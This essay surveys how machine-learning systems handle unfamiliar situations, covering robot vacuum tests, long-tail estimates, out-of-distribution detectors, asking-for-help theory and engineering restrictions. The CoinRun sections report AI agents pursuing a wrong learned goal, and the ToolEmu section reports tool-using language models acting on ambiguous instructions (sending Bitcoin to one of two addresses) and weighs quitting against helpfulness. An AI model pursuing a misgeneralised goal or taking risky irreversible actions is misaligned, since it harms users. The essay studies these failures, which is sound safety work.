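The j7+ does what iRobot promised, at least with the hazards that testers tried. *iRobot Roomba j7+ Robot Vacuum Review* (2021), which the product-testing site RTINGS last updated in July 2025, found that the robot consistently recognised and avoided pet waste. It was unlikely to get stuck on socks or power cables, although it might nudge a shoe. It did slightly worse on carpet than on bare floor, but the drop was much smaller than for some competitors.

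The j7+ kept so far from obstacles that it left some of the floor around them dirty. RTINGS compared it with the eufy E20, which measures distances by laser (lidar). The E20 got closer to objects and cleaned more of the floor, but occasionally hit something or got stuck. The Roborock S8+, which also has lidar, navigated much better than the j7+ in poor light, which matters for a run at 1.30 in the morning. But the j7+ was far better at spotting hazards.

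The newer j9+ has not done better on every count. *iRobot Roomba j9+ Robot Vacuum Review* (2024) reports that when the j9+ was retested on the same day in July 2025, it spotted shoes and pet waste fairly consistently on bare floor, but bumped into cords and socks quite often and regularly hit hazards on carpet. We don't know how its training data differed from the j7+'s, so this is weak evidence either way about whether training on more pictures helps.

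These tests mostly used hazards that iRobot had trained its robots to recognise. They are strong evidence that the company filled those gaps, but we can learn little from them about objects nobody had thought of. RTINGS accidentally tested one such object while measuring how well the j9+ cleaned cracks. The testers had taped printed labels to the floor, which any visitor would have ignored, but the robot treated them as obstacles and cleaned only a small part of the test area. The mistake did little harm, though the testers had to delete the robot's map and start again to get it to clean the rest.

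### More homes, or more data from the same homes

Robots with arms are a better test of how far training can go, because researchers have deliberately varied the number of places in the training data. Physical Intelligence, an American robotics company, did this in *π0.5* (2025) with a wheeled, two-armed robot that did chores such as putting dishes in a sink and making a bed. Its researchers trained versions of the network that controlled the robot on data from 3, 12, 22, 53, 82 and 104 locations, then tested them in homes that were not in the training data. They used the same number of examples for every version, so they could test the effect of the variety of places separately from the amount of data.

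Performance generally rose with the number of training locations. The version trained on 104 locations did about as well as one whose training had included the test homes. For these chores, a surprisingly small number of homes, roughly a hundred, was enough to remove most of the disadvantage of working in an unfamiliar one. This is an impressive result for the first view.

The result also depended on data from outside the hundred homes. In the first phase of training for the full model, 97.6% of the examples came from sources other than mobile robots doing housework, including other kinds of robot and material from the web. The test homes were new, but they contained ordinary things such as sinks, plates and beds. An object the robot had never seen, even in an ordinary kitchen, would be a much bigger change from its training.

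Lin, Hu and colleagues had found a similar pattern on a smaller scale in *Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2024). They used hand-held grippers to record people doing tasks such as pouring water, in up to 32 settings with different objects. The robot's performance in new settings improved roughly as a power law in the number of training settings and objects. Once they had enough demonstrations for each setting, adding more had little effect. Four people could collect enough data in one afternoon for about 90% success on each of two tasks, in new places with new objects.

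A power law means that each further improvement costs more than the last. Suppose the failure rate falls as

f(n) = c / n^b

where n is the number of settings, c is a constant and b measures how fast the failures disappear. Take b = 0.5, a value chosen only for illustration. If the robot fails 10% of the time after training in 32 settings, it needs 3,200 settings to get down to 1% and 320,000 to reach 0.1%.

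Whether a 10% failure rate is good enough depends on the task. With five to ten accidents in two years, Becca would still have had a smeared floor once every two to four years if her robot had avoided nine messes out of ten. She might have been content with that, but nobody would accept the same rate from a car approaching pedestrians.

### The long tail

Most of the objects a robot vacuum runs into belong to a few common kinds, such as socks and cables. A very large number of other kinds, such as spilled chili, each turn up rarely. Statisticians call these rare kinds a *long tail*. There is a simple way to estimate how much of the tail is missing from a dataset.

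The method is the Good-Turing estimate, which the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953 and credited to Alan Turing. Let N be the number of sightings so far and N₁ the number of kinds that have turned up exactly once. The chance that the next sighting is of a kind never seen before is then

P(new) ≈ N₁ / N

If you remove one sighting at random, the remaining ones will lack its kind only if it was the only example of that kind. That is true of N₁ of the N sightings, so the removed object would have been new with probability N₁/N. The next object has almost the same probability of being new, provided that it comes from the same range of situations.

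Suppose a developer has 10,000 sightings of objects on floors, and 150 kinds of object appear exactly once. The estimated chance that the next object is of a new kind is 150/10,000, or 1.5%. A vacuum that comes across 20 objects a day would then encounter 20 × 0.015 = 0.3 new kinds a day, or about one every three days.

More data reduces the chance of meeting a new kind, but how quickly depends on how many rare kinds there are and how often each appears. If the chance fell in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of sightings, then collecting a hundred times as many, a million in all, would cut it to 0.15%. The vacuum would then meet a new kind about once a month, but a million such vacuums would together still do so 30,000 times a day.

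Most new objects are harmless. If one new kind in a hundred is something that smears, burns or breaks, the household with the smaller data set will meet one about every 333 days. The robot may also handle a new object correctly. It can steer around a garden gnome without knowing what one is, and training is meant to produce this kind of generalisation. The Good-Turing figure therefore estimates how often the robot has to generalise to a new kind of object, and the robot's failure rate should be lower.

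The estimate also depends on what counts as a kind. If red socks and blue socks are different kinds, there will be far more single sightings than if all socks are one kind. The developer should separate kinds where the robot ought to behave differently, but that requires knowing which differences matter.

The other choice is where the sightings come from. Ten thousand sightings in a single flat would include very few kinds seen only once, since the same chairs and shoes would keep reappearing. The estimate would be low, which would be accurate for that flat but not for the one next door. This is probably part of why new settings helped Lin and colleagues' robot more than further demonstrations in the old ones. A developer with a large data set from a few homes can also get a reassuringly low estimate that doesn't apply to most customers' homes.

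### A world that keeps changing

Plaut's first objection is that the world changes, while the Good-Turing estimate applies to one that stays the same. He accepts that broader training probably helps, but thinks it impossible to cover every situation in a sufficiently general setting. Even a data set that covered everything on the day of training would become outdated, because a machine may later meet something that wasn't possible then. For example, a pet-shop chain might start selling a new kind of gel litter that no earlier photograph could show.

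The best reply is that training can continue after the product goes on sale. Software updates let iRobot add to the hazards the j7+ could recognise. The list for a later model, the Combo j7+, includes clothes, backpacks, pet bowls and pet toys as well as shoes and socks. Owners can also choose to share pictures of the obstacles their robots find, so a problem in one home can help train the robots in all the others. New data only has to be added quickly enough that few people are harmed in the meantime.

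Suppose that a million robots are in use, that one in a thousand encounters the new gel litter each month, and that collecting pictures, retraining and sending out an update takes three months. About 3,000 households will encounter the litter before the fix arrives. That may be acceptable if the result is a dirty rug. But Plaut distinguishes errors that people can adequately repair from errors they cannot, and learning from the first 3,000 cases is hard to defend for errors of the second kind.

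Another problem is that the system is best at collecting pictures of things the robot already notices. When the j7+ identifies a hazard or obstacle, it sends its owner a photograph at the end of the cleaning job, according to iRobot's fact sheet. If the robot mistakes the litter for clear floor, it identifies nothing and may have no photograph to send. iRobot will then learn of the worst mistakes only if an owner complains, much as Apple heard about the ski slopes from dispatchers.

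Updates also depend on someone continuing to pay for them. By February 2026, Fortune's *iRobot* page carried a headline describing the company as a "bankrupt robot vacuum maker". Bankruptcy does not necessarily end support for a product, but a household may still be using a vacuum after its maker stops collecting pictures.

On balance, the reply works for minor, common mistakes in products that sell in large numbers. The objection still mostly holds where a single failure does great damage, or where there are too few machines for lessons from the first accident to improve the others much.

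### The vase on the counter

Plaut's second objection would hold even if the world never changed. Suppose a robot has learned to make coffee in kitchens where the counter held only mugs and ingredients, and one day there is a vase in the way. Any person would say the robot should avoid breaking the vase, but Plaut points out that the training data is compatible with breaking it being bad, good or neutral, because the robot never saw a vase in training.

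The argument can be put more exactly. Let R_A and R_B be two ways of scoring what the robot does. They agree on every situation s in the training data:

R_A(s) = R_B(s) for every s in training

But R_A gives a large penalty for breaking a vase and R_B gives none. A robot that learns only from those situations gets the same information whichever score its owner has in mind, so it learns the same behaviour. If the two scores call for different behaviour around the vase, the robot must be wrong under one of them. A million more recordings of tidy counters would not help, because the two scores agree on those too.

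Plaut concedes that adding vases to the training data would deal with vases, but argues that there will always be another object. A defender of the first view can answer that the robot's ignorance comes from its narrow training. Recordings of coffee-making don't show whether a vase is valuable, but an enormous amount of other material does. People write with regret about breaking vases, sell vases, and pack them in paper when they move house. A robot also trained on such material would have plenty of evidence against R_B, even if it had never seen a vase next to a coffee machine. The large share of outside data in Physical Intelligence's training gives this answer some support, although a robot could succeed at chores in an unfamiliar home without knowing what to leave alone there.

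Training can also teach a default. If the examples include hundreds of unrelated objects on the counter, and the demonstrator always works around them, the robot may learn to leave alone whatever the task does not require it to touch. That would protect the vase and many other objects. The default would sometimes be wrong, as the j9+ was about the paper labels, but leaving an object where it is usually does less damage than knocking it over.

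This answers the example well but the general argument less well. Wider data removes the ambiguity where people mostly agree, as they do about vases, but it helps much less where the right action depends on facts about one household. A chipped mug beside the sink might be rubbish, or it might be the last thing somebody has from a grandparent. From recordings of a hundred thousand other kitchens, the robot can learn only which is more common. The owner knows which it is, so Plaut would have the robot recognise that it is unsure and ask.

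## Second view: detect the unfamiliar, then stop or ask

A robot can ask its owner about a chipped mug only if it detects its own uncertainty. Plaut's proposal depends on this kind of detection. He thinks training can never cover every situation, so he wants a machine to act cautiously in unfamiliar ones, either by asking for help or by taking an action known to be safe.

Plaut reasons that developers presumably saw a system behave acceptably before they released it, so if it then does harm, something about its situation has probably changed. He cites 2018 work by Zech and colleagues, in which networks trained to find pneumonia in one hospital's X-rays did worse on X-rays from other hospitals. He allows for exceptions, since a fault may have been too rare for the tests to catch, or the developers may have known about it and released the system anyway.

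A person could instead watch the machine all the time. Plaut thinks there will soon be too many machines for that, and that people react too slowly to check every action in advance. A second AI system could do the watching, but it might fail in the same unfamiliar situation. If machines ask for help themselves, one person can look after many of them, but each machine still needs a safe fallback while it waits for an answer. Some uncertainty can't be removed, as with a coin toss, and in those cases Plaut would let the supervisor decide whether to take the risk.

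The obvious objection is that the machines would ask too many questions. The vacuum in the Good-Turing example met a new kind of object about once every three days, so it would ask its owner about ten questions a month, which many owners would accept. But a company that answered for a million such vacuums would get about 300,000 questions a day. Plaut concedes that asking may become impractical when there are too many machines per supervisor. He replies that nobody should use machines for high-stakes work without at least partial supervision, though he expects commercial pressure to use them that way anyway.

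### How detectors work

An OOD detector scores each input by how unfamiliar it seems and flags any input whose score exceeds a threshold. Most detectors rely on one of three signals.

The simplest is the probability of the top class. The system flags an input when

max(p_1, …, p_K) < τ

where p_1 to p_K are the softmax probabilities and τ is the threshold. The developer can set τ using familiar examples. If 5% of them fall below τ, then about 5% of familiar inputs will cause false alarms in use. This needs no extra training, but it fails if the network is confident about strange inputs, as networks often are.

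Other detectors measure distance from the training examples. They usually compare the network's internal descriptions of pictures, because two photographs of the same sock can differ in almost every pixel. A detector may look up the nearest training example, or it may summarise all of them. Deep-SVDD, a learned detector of the second kind, trains a network φ to place familiar inputs close to a fixed point c. Its score for an input x is the squared distance

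‖φ(x) − c‖²

The third signal is disagreement among networks. A developer trains several networks, called an ensemble, on the same data from different random starting points. Training makes them agree on the examples but not elsewhere. If five networks give "clear floor" probabilities of 98%, 97%, 99%, 98% and 97%, the picture is probably familiar. If they give 95%, 20%, 70%, 5% and 60%, it probably isn't. This method fails when all the networks have learned the same wrong pattern from the data.

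Even a good detector raises mostly false alarms if unfamiliar inputs are rare. Suppose that 10 patches of floor in 10,000 have something unfamiliar on them, and that a detector catches 95% of these while wrongly flagging 5% of the rest. It will raise about 509 alarms, fewer than 10 of them correct. The owner who was happy with ten questions a month may stop reading the alarms.

Machines that act pose a further difficulty for detectors, because the change may be in how the world responds rather than how it looks. *Guaranteeing Out-Of-Distribution Detection in Deep RL via Transition Estimation* (2025) describes a detector that models how one situation normally leads to the next. The paper reports better detection than three earlier methods across several kinds of change. This is partly because some of those methods were not intended for every kind, and one cannot detect random disturbances.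 A developer choosing a detector therefore has to guess what kind of change to expect.

### Do detectors measure the right thing?

*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) argues that detectors that reuse a classifier trained only on familiar categories do not test whether an input is unfamiliar. A network trained to tell cats from dogs, for example, has not had to learn to recognise when an image shows neither. If it is shown an aeroplane with some feature that distinguishes cats from dogs, it may confidently call the aeroplane a cat.

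The criticism applies to both confidence and distance. Low confidence can mean that a picture is ambiguous rather than unfamiliar. A vacuum may have low confidence about whether a dark strip under a sofa is a cord or a shadow, even after training on thousands of both. Distance has a similar flaw because the network's internal description contains mainly what helped it separate the training categories. A harmless new rug can look far from everything in training, while the syrup that shares a cord's internal description looks familiar. Li and colleagues argue that larger networks and more data do not remove the problem, because the classifier is still learning to tell categories apart, not to detect unfamiliar inputs.

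Fang, Li and colleagues (2022) proved in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* that no method can learn OOD detection in general. Learning it here means that, given enough familiar examples, the method comes close to the best detector it could have chosen, whatever unfamiliar inputs turn up later.

One of their results covers cases where familiar and unfamiliar inputs overlap. Suppose the training photographs include a few brown dog toys. In one house, every brown lump on the floor is a toy, while in another, most are a new kind of mess that looks the same on camera. The method produces the same detector for both houses because the training photographs are the same. That detector does badly in the first house if it flags brown lumps and badly in the second if it doesn't.

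Even when familiar and unfamiliar inputs do not overlap, learning can be impossible if there are infinitely many possible inputs and the method chooses from a set of detectors of limited complexity. But Fang and colleagues also found conditions that make learning possible, for example when the number of possible inputs is finite, the two kinds of input do not overlap, and the method has a rich enough set of detectors to choose from. They point out that real applications may not meet the conditions of the impossibility results. So the theorem rules out a detector that works everywhere, but a developer who knows something about the setting may still be able to build a good one.

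### When to skip a patch

A machine needs a rule for deciding what to do with a detector's score. The standard rule, from Chow's *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff* (1970), compares the expected loss from answering with the loss from abstaining.

For the vacuum, let p be the probability that there is mess on the next patch of floor. If the robot cleans the patch, the expected cost is p × C_smear, where C_smear is the cost of smearing mess. If it skips the patch, the cost is C_dirty, the cost of leaving it dirty. It should therefore skip when

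p × C_smear > C_dirty

or, dividing both sides by C_smear, when p > C_dirty / C_smear. If a smeared rug is 200 times as bad as a dusty patch, the costs are 200 and 1 and the threshold is 1/200, or 0.5%. A vacuum that is 99% sure the floor is clear should still skip the patch if the other 1% is mess.

If p is correct, no other rule has a lower expected cost, but p comes from the network and may be wrong. In the earlier softmax example, "pet mess" had a probability of 10%, so the vacuum would skip the patch. Tripling the scores lowered that probability to 0.24%, which is below the threshold, so the vacuum would drive on. If a network's scores grow as its inputs become stranger, the vacuum can therefore switch from skipping to driving in the situations that call for the most caution.

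Spilled chili causes a different error. The network's near-zero estimate for pet mess may be correct, but the damage depends on whether the chili smears, and the network has no category for that. If the chance of smearing is really 30%, driving over the chili has an expected loss of 0.3 × 200 = 60, against 1 for skipping it. On familiar floors, a developer can check the estimates by counting. Of 10,000 patches rated at 0.5%, about 50 should have mess on them. This check is impossible for a kind of object that has never appeared, because there are no examples to count.

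A plain threshold can work with probabilities that are too poorly calibrated for Chow's rule. Plaut and two colleagues tested 15 language models on five sets of multiple-choice questions. The models tuned for conversation were poorly calibrated, and the more capable ones were no better calibrated. But the probability of the top answer still helped to predict whether it was right, and it did so better in more capable models. Plaut gives the example of a model that always reports 90% when it is right and 80% when it is wrong. Chow's rule would go wrong with those figures, but a threshold of 85% would separate right from wrong answers perfectly. Someone still has to find that threshold using questions with known answers, and it may not work for other kinds of questions.

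### The agent that ran past the coin

The best-known experiment on this kind of failure uses CoinRun, a simple video game. A program that chooses actions, called an agent, starts at the left of a level and has to jump over obstacles and avoid enemies to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents by reinforcement learning, which adjusts an agent's behaviour to earn more reward. The only reward was 10 points for reaching the coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall.

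The researchers then put the coin in random places. The agents still jumped and dodged well, but they generally ran past the coin to the end of the level. This is *goal misgeneralisation*, in which a trained system competently pursues a goal that matched the intended one in training but doesn't in new conditions. Langosco and colleagues distinguish it from capability failures, in which the agent gets stuck or dies. They consider it potentially more dangerous because an agent can use its skill to reach arbitrarily bad outcomes.

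"Move right" describes the agent's behaviour better than "go to the wall". When the researchers made the wall permeable, the agent reached it 114 times and kept going right every time. Another part of the same system, which estimates how much reward is still to come, gave its highest values just in front of the wall, and whether a coin was visible made no discernible difference to them. The two parts had therefore learned different wrong goals from the same training.

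The failure is easy to miss in the results, because the coin is often in the agent's path. *CoinRun* (2023), a later attempt to fix the problem, tested a program that ignored the coin and switched at random between running and jumping to the right. This program got the coin 55.5% of the time. An ordinarily trained agent did only 3.63 percentage points better, while the modified agent got the coin 71.7% of the time.

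Similar things happened in other games. In one maze, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find a yellow line, then offered it a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem 89% of the time. The training data did not show whether colour or shape mattered, much as recordings of tidy counters did not show what a robot should do about a vase.

More varied training helps a lot. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in 2% of the training levels, the agents pursued it far more reliably. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) repeated the experiment in *Goal Misgeneralization* with coins spread over the last 20% of the level, and their agent handled coins placed anywhere. This is good evidence for the first view, but in both cases the researchers already knew what the training data had left ambiguous.

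*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) relaxes that requirement. Its method works without anyone specifying which levels separate the right goal from the wrong one, but it must be able to train on such levels once it finds them, with a reliable reward for the right goal. If no such level is available before deployment, the paper suggests that other assumptions may be necessary and points to work on asking for help.

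### Asking for help in CoinRun

Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues did that work in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (2024). They trained one agent with the coin always on the right and a second agent, the expert, with the coin in random places. The first agent then played 1,000 levels with random coins. At each step it could ask the expert what to do, then take control again. The researchers compared methods by how often the agent got the coin for a given number of requests.

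Five of the methods used the probabilities the agent gave to its possible actions, including the top-class probability. All five did better than no help, even when the agent asked rarely. But the agent mostly asked at the far right wall, after it had already missed the coin, and seldom when the coin came into view. A threshold that would flag 20% of the moments in ordinary levels also flagged close to 20% in the altered levels, so the altered levels hardly registered as unfamiliar.

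Trinh and colleagues then tried Deep-SVDD, both on the raw picture and on the agent's internal description of it. The version based on the internal description clearly beat the methods based on action probabilities. They also tested a method that asked for help at random, with the same probability at every step. It significantly outperformed the five methods based on action probabilities and did about as well as Deep-SVDD. The researchers suspect this was because many of the random requests came early, before the agent had passed the coin.

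To find out whether better timing was possible, the researchers trained two rules for when to ask, using the altered levels themselves, which a developer could not normally do. Both rules did far better than every other method. The one that used the raw picture asked 11.4% of the time when the coin was visible and never when it wasn't. The other, which used the agent's internal description, asked 6.1% of the time when the coin was visible and 13.4% when it wasn't. It had learned to ask near ledges, where coins often happened to be.

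Trinh and colleagues conclude that the agent's internal description probably did not include the coin. In training, the agent could earn full reward by moving right, without tracking the small yellow coin. Li and colleagues identify the same fault in classifiers. A detector that relies on the features a network has learned cannot detect anything those features leave out.

In later tests by Czempin and colleagues, which Plaut describes from a 2026 paper still under review, the expert instead kept control for the rest of the level once the agent asked for help. The new baseline decided at random, at the start of each level, whether to hand over control. Neither an ensemble nor Deep-SVDD beat it. The two best methods were the top-class probability and a rule that asked with a fixed probability at every step.

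The second of these is the random method that did well in 2024. When a single request hands over the whole level, the method favours levels that are taking a long time. The probability that the agent has asked by step t is

1 − (1 − q)^t

With q = 1%, the chance that the agent has asked for help is about 39% after 50 steps and 95% after 300. An agent that finds the coin quickly will often finish without help, while one stuck at the wall will almost certainly get help. Plaut points out that this works only because going to the wall does no harm in CoinRun. If the wall killed the agent, the request would often come too late. The top-class probability did worse than random requests in 2024 but was among the best methods in 2026. The change in how control passes to the expert may explain this, since a late request is more useful if the expert stays to finish the level.

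A warning can come too late even for an agent with the right goal. *Generalizing from a few environments in safety-critical reinforcement learning* (2019) found that ensembles did about as well in CoinRun as an ordinary agent, and suggests that the danger was hard to predict because it was delayed. An agent that jumps towards lava lands in it several steps later and cannot change course in the air, so a detector has to raise the alarm before the jump.

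Developers also have to tune a rule for when to ask for help without seeing the conditions it will face. *YRC-Bench* (2025), a set of tests for such rules, includes a weakened agent that has had half the usual training or, for a robot arm, 10 demonstrations instead of 100. Its performance on familiar tasks is used to simulate the full agent struggling on unfamiliar ones. This may work well when the full agent's problem is a lack of skill. But in CoinRun, a half-trained agent that has learned to move right will still find the coin there on familiar levels, so its mistakes will not reveal that it has the wrong goal.

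All this evidence comes from small games, and Plaut notes that CoinRun's shift is unusually subtle. Moving the coin changes only a few pixels. Detectors could do much better when the whole picture changes. But a robot vacuum may face a similarly subtle shift, since dog mess is also a small object on an otherwise familiar floor.

### Heaven or Hell

The experiments do not show whether cautious learning could work even in principle. Most mathematical guarantees for learning machines assume that the machine can try everything and recover from any mistake. Plaut objects that a robotic surgeon must not learn this way. He illustrates the difficulty with a problem called "Heaven or Hell", in which a machine has two possible actions, neither of which can be undone. One leads to a reward of 1 at every later step, and the other to a reward of 0. The machine has no information about which is which,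 so if it can learn only by trying, no method can guarantee a good result.

A person who knows the answer changes the problem. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, call this person a mentor and use "catastrophe" for any irreparable harm. If μ_t is the chance of avoiding catastrophe at step t, given that none has happened yet, the chance of getting through all T steps is

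μ_1 × μ_2 × … × μ_T

Small risks compound quickly over many steps. If each step has a 99.9% chance of being safe, the chance of getting through 1,000 steps safely is only 37%.

Their first result is that, in the worst case, any method either keeps asking the mentor at a steady rate or is almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even if the mentor could always avoid one. The mentor's help is enough under two further conditions, one of which is that the mentor's way of deciding belongs to a known class that is simple enough to learn. For some such classes, some method makes no more than a fixed number of mistakes however long it runs.

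The other condition is *local generalisation*, which means that advice for one situation is nearly as good in a similar one. Write m(s) for the mentor's action in situation s, and μ(s, a) for the chance of avoiding catastrophe if the machine takes action a there. For any two situations s and s′, there must be a constant L such that

|μ(s, m(s)) − μ(s, m(s′))| ≤ L × distance(s, s′)

To use this, the machine works out which action its ordinary learning procedure would take, then looks for the most similar past situation in which the mentor chose that action. If that situation is within a set distance of the current one, the machine takes the action. Otherwise it asks the mentor and stores the answer. Over a long enough run, the machine avoids catastrophe almost as well as the mentor does, and the rate at which it asks falls towards zero.

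*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extended this from avoiding catastrophe to doing the job well. The machine earns nearly as much reward as its mentor in a world with infinitely many situations and no chance to start again. The mentor does not have to be perfect, but the machine is only guaranteed to approach the mentor's standard.

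"Long enough" can be very long. If n numbers describe each situation, the bound on the number of questions for avoiding catastrophe grows as

T^((2n+1)/(2n+2))

Ignoring constants, the bound over a million steps is about 32,000 questions for n = 1 and about 530,000 for n = 10. A camera picture contains many thousands of numbers, so a machine that compared raw pictures could ask a question at nearly every step and stay within the bound. The actual number may be lower, and a good short description of the picture would help, but the theorem does not provide one.

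The proof also assumes that the machine can measure similarity perfectly, which Plaut calls unrealistic, and that each situation is described in a suitable way. He gives the example of a 3 mm spot and a 3.1 mm spot on an X-ray, which would normally carry similar risks. If the risk jumped at 3 mm, local generalisation would fail under a description based on size alone, and a better description would have to place the two spots far apart. Similarly, a useful description for a vacuum would place a brown sock far from dog mess. Much of the detectors' failure in CoinRun was a failure to find such a description. Plaut considers it an open question whether existing detectors measure similarity suitably.

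*Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2025) considers a machine that has no mentor to ask. At each step it must choose between its trained routine and a safe fallback that earns no reward. The routine does well in familiar situations but may do enormous damage in unfamiliar ones. When the machine chooses the fallback, it does not find out what the routine would have done, so a machine that always chooses the fallback never learns anything.

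What makes learning possible is the assumption that results get worse gradually. If the routine earns r(0) in a fully familiar situation, then at distance d from it the routine earns at least

r(0) − L × d

If r(0) = 1 and L = 2, the worst possible result is 0 at a distance of 0.5 and −1 at a distance of 1. The possible harm is small enough that the machine can try the routine a few times at these distances and stop wherever the results are bad. At a distance of 100 the worst result is −199, so it abstains. It explores a larger region when it has more steps ahead of it. Liaw and Plaut prove that its average shortfall, compared with the best possible choices, shrinks towards zero.

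They also assume that each situation is drawn independently from one fixed distribution. This assumption fits a moving robot poorly, because the robot's next situation depends on what it has just done. The fallback also has to be safe, and stopping is not safe for every machine.

Both theorems answer the objection that Plaut's approach is impossible in principle. Plaut hopes the algorithm with a mentor will support the general strategy of following an ordinary routine and asking for help when a situation is unfamiliar. He does not intend the algorithm itself for practical use.

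### Telling language models that they may quit

Bonagiri, Kumaraguru and colleagues (2025) tried a much simpler method in *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself*. They took language models that use software tools, for example to send money or unlock a door, and told the models they could quit.

The researchers used ToolEmu, a collection of 144 tasks in which the user means no harm but leaves out something important. In one example, a user wants to move all their Bitcoin to an address saved in a note, but the note contains two addresses. Another language model simulates the tools, so no real money moves. A language model also scores each run from 0 to 3 for safety and for helpfulness.

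Each of 12 models attempted the tasks with three sets of instructions. The first did not mention quitting. The second added that the model could quit at any time. The third required it to quit in certain cases, such as when it could not rule out negative consequences or needed more information to act safely. A researcher who did not know the details of the experiment wrote the third set.

Permission to quit, on its own, raised the average safety score by 0.17. The explicit instruction raised it by 0.40 and lowered helpfulness by only 0.03. Bonagiri and colleagues describe a "compulsion to act" that permission does not overcome. In the Bitcoin example, a model with permission to quit identified both addresses but sent the money to the first one. With the explicit instruction, it stopped and asked which address to use.

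The averages conceal large differences between models:

| Model | Safety, no mention of quitting | Safety, told when to quit | Change in helpfulness | Tasks quit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 1.008 | 2.223 | −0.015 | 72.22% |
| GPT-4o | 0.894 | 1.866 | −0.312 | 57.64% |
| GPT-5 | 1.783 | 2.113 | −0.056 | 11.81% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.272 | 0.387 | +0.145 | 2.08% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.450 | 0.410 | +0.034 | 0.00% |

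The six proprietary models gained 0.64 in safety on average and lost about 0.10 in helpfulness. The open-weight models, which anyone can download, gained only about 0.15 in safety and became slightly more helpful, which makes the overall loss in helpfulness look small.

The tasks also favour quitting. Each has an important gap in its instructions, and the simulated tools are set up to make failure likely. Most models started with a helpfulness score of around 1 out of 3 or lower, so quitting could not lower it much. A model that makes no risky use of its tools gets full marks for safety, even if it does nothing. The results are therefore weak evidence of how often a model with these instructions would abandon an ordinary task that it could have finished safely.

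It is also unclear whether quitting caused the improvement. The explicit instruction mentions negative consequences and careful action as well as quitting, and the experiment had no control in which models received a safety warning without the option to quit. The scores suggest that the missing control matters. Llama 3.3 70B quit three of the 144 tasks. Even if quitting had raised the score on each from 0 to 3, the average would have risen by only 9/144, or about 0.06, but it rose by 0.115. With permission alone, the same model never quit and still gained 0.096. Some of these gains may be chance, or the wording may have made the model more careful in the tasks it finished. Plaut acknowledges the problem and plans to add the control.

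## Third view: limit where the device works and what harm it can do

A language model that is allowed to quit still has to judge when to quit. Some engineers would rather not depend on the machine's judgement. They argue that nobody can prepare a device for every surprise, so its makers should limit where it works and how much damage it can do there.

Rodney Brooks, who co-founded iRobot, makes this case in *Rodney Brooks’ Three Laws of Artificial Intelligence*. His first law is that people who see an AI system perform one task assume it is competent at related ones, and usually overestimate it by a lot. A person who can clean a floor would also walk around dog mess, so an owner who sees a vacuum clean well may expect the same of it. His second law is that most successful systems have a person somewhere in the loop who makes up for their mistakes. His third is that a system deployed without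 "carefully boxing in" its use will meet a long tail of special cases that take decades to find and fix.

Brooks contrasts chess with driving. Chess programs eventually beat every human player through brute force, but in a game where no unexpected pieces appear. Drivers encounter blizzards, tumbleweeds and loose sheets of styrofoam. They deal with these using abilities that have little to do with driving, and Brooks thinks a system without such abilities needs training for each of these hazards.

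He also claims that each fix is "AI-complete", meaning roughly that making it takes a more capable AI system than the fixed one. This seems too strong, since the j7+ avoids dog mess and is still only a vacuum. The claim is more plausible for the whole tail, because no one can photograph everything that might land on a floor.

### Robots that only react

Brooks had been building deliberately simple robots long before the Roomba. MIT Technology Review's *Rodney Brooks* reports that he got the idea from watching insects, which hunt, feed and dodge a slapping hand without first working out a plan. He stopped programming robots with complicated mathematics and gave them simple rules instead, starting with one he named Allen.

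The blog A History of AI describes Brooks's design, which he called subsumption. Simple behaviours run side by side in layers, each connected directly to sensors and motors. The lowest layer avoids obstacles, the next makes the robot wander, and further layers can make it follow walls or explore. A later robot, Herbert, used this design to collect empty cans from offices. Brooks's principle was to use the world as its own model, so the robot keeps sensing the room instead of relying on a stored description of it.

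Joe Jones, the co-inventor on the Roomba patent, became interested in reactive machines in 1988 while working on small robots at MIT's AI laboratory, according to *Joe Jones* (Reese, 2015). A year later he built the Rug Warrior, which had bump sensors and a sweeper made from a bottle brush. Nautilus' *Don’t Fear the Robot* quotes him as calling it the Roomba's "earliest conceptual ancestor". The Rug Warrior picked up simulated dirt at a demonstration but was not robust enough to clean his apartment.

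The approach suits a vacuum well. People move chairs every day, so a map would go out of date, and a robot without one avoids that problem. It also needs very little computing power. Its ordinary mistakes do little harm, since a slow bump does no damage and the robot will probably cross a missed patch later.

But the world can serve as its own model only to the extent that the robot's sensors detect it, and Newton's vacuum had no sensor for what it was spreading. A robot that reacts only to its current readings also has no record that the floor behind it used to be clean. *Brooks*, a set of University at Buffalo teaching notes on Brooks's work, objects that memory, reasoning and taking advice all require concepts, and therefore internal representations. For example, an owner can't tell a purely reactive robot to avoid the rug tonight if nothing inside it represents the rug.

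Brooks's position was milder than this objection suggests. In a passage quoted in the historical study *Intelligence without Representation*, he rejected the traditional complete models of the world but allowed partial ones. A vacuum could therefore store the outline of a forbidden area and otherwise keep reacting to its surroundings.

### Stating the conditions

Engineers who build automated vehicles write down the conditions a system is meant for, such as driving below a certain speed on motorways in dry weather, and call these conditions the *operational design domain*. iRobot did something similar, less formally, when it told owners to keep the Roomba off anything wet and to supervise pets.

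The main advantage of a restriction is that nobody has to list the surprises it prevents. A closed kitchen door keeps the vacuum away from spilled chili, a new kind of gel litter and anything else that might land on the floor there.

Restriction also makes tests more informative. Suppose a device completes *n* test runs without an accident, and the runs are independent and typical of its use. The highest accident rate *p* that is still reasonably compatible with this record (at the usual 95% level) satisfies

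(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

After 1,000 test runs without an accident, the true rate could still be 0.3%, or about one accident a year for a vacuum that runs every night. Even that holds only if the tests resemble real use, which is easier to arrange for one type of floor than for every home in the country.

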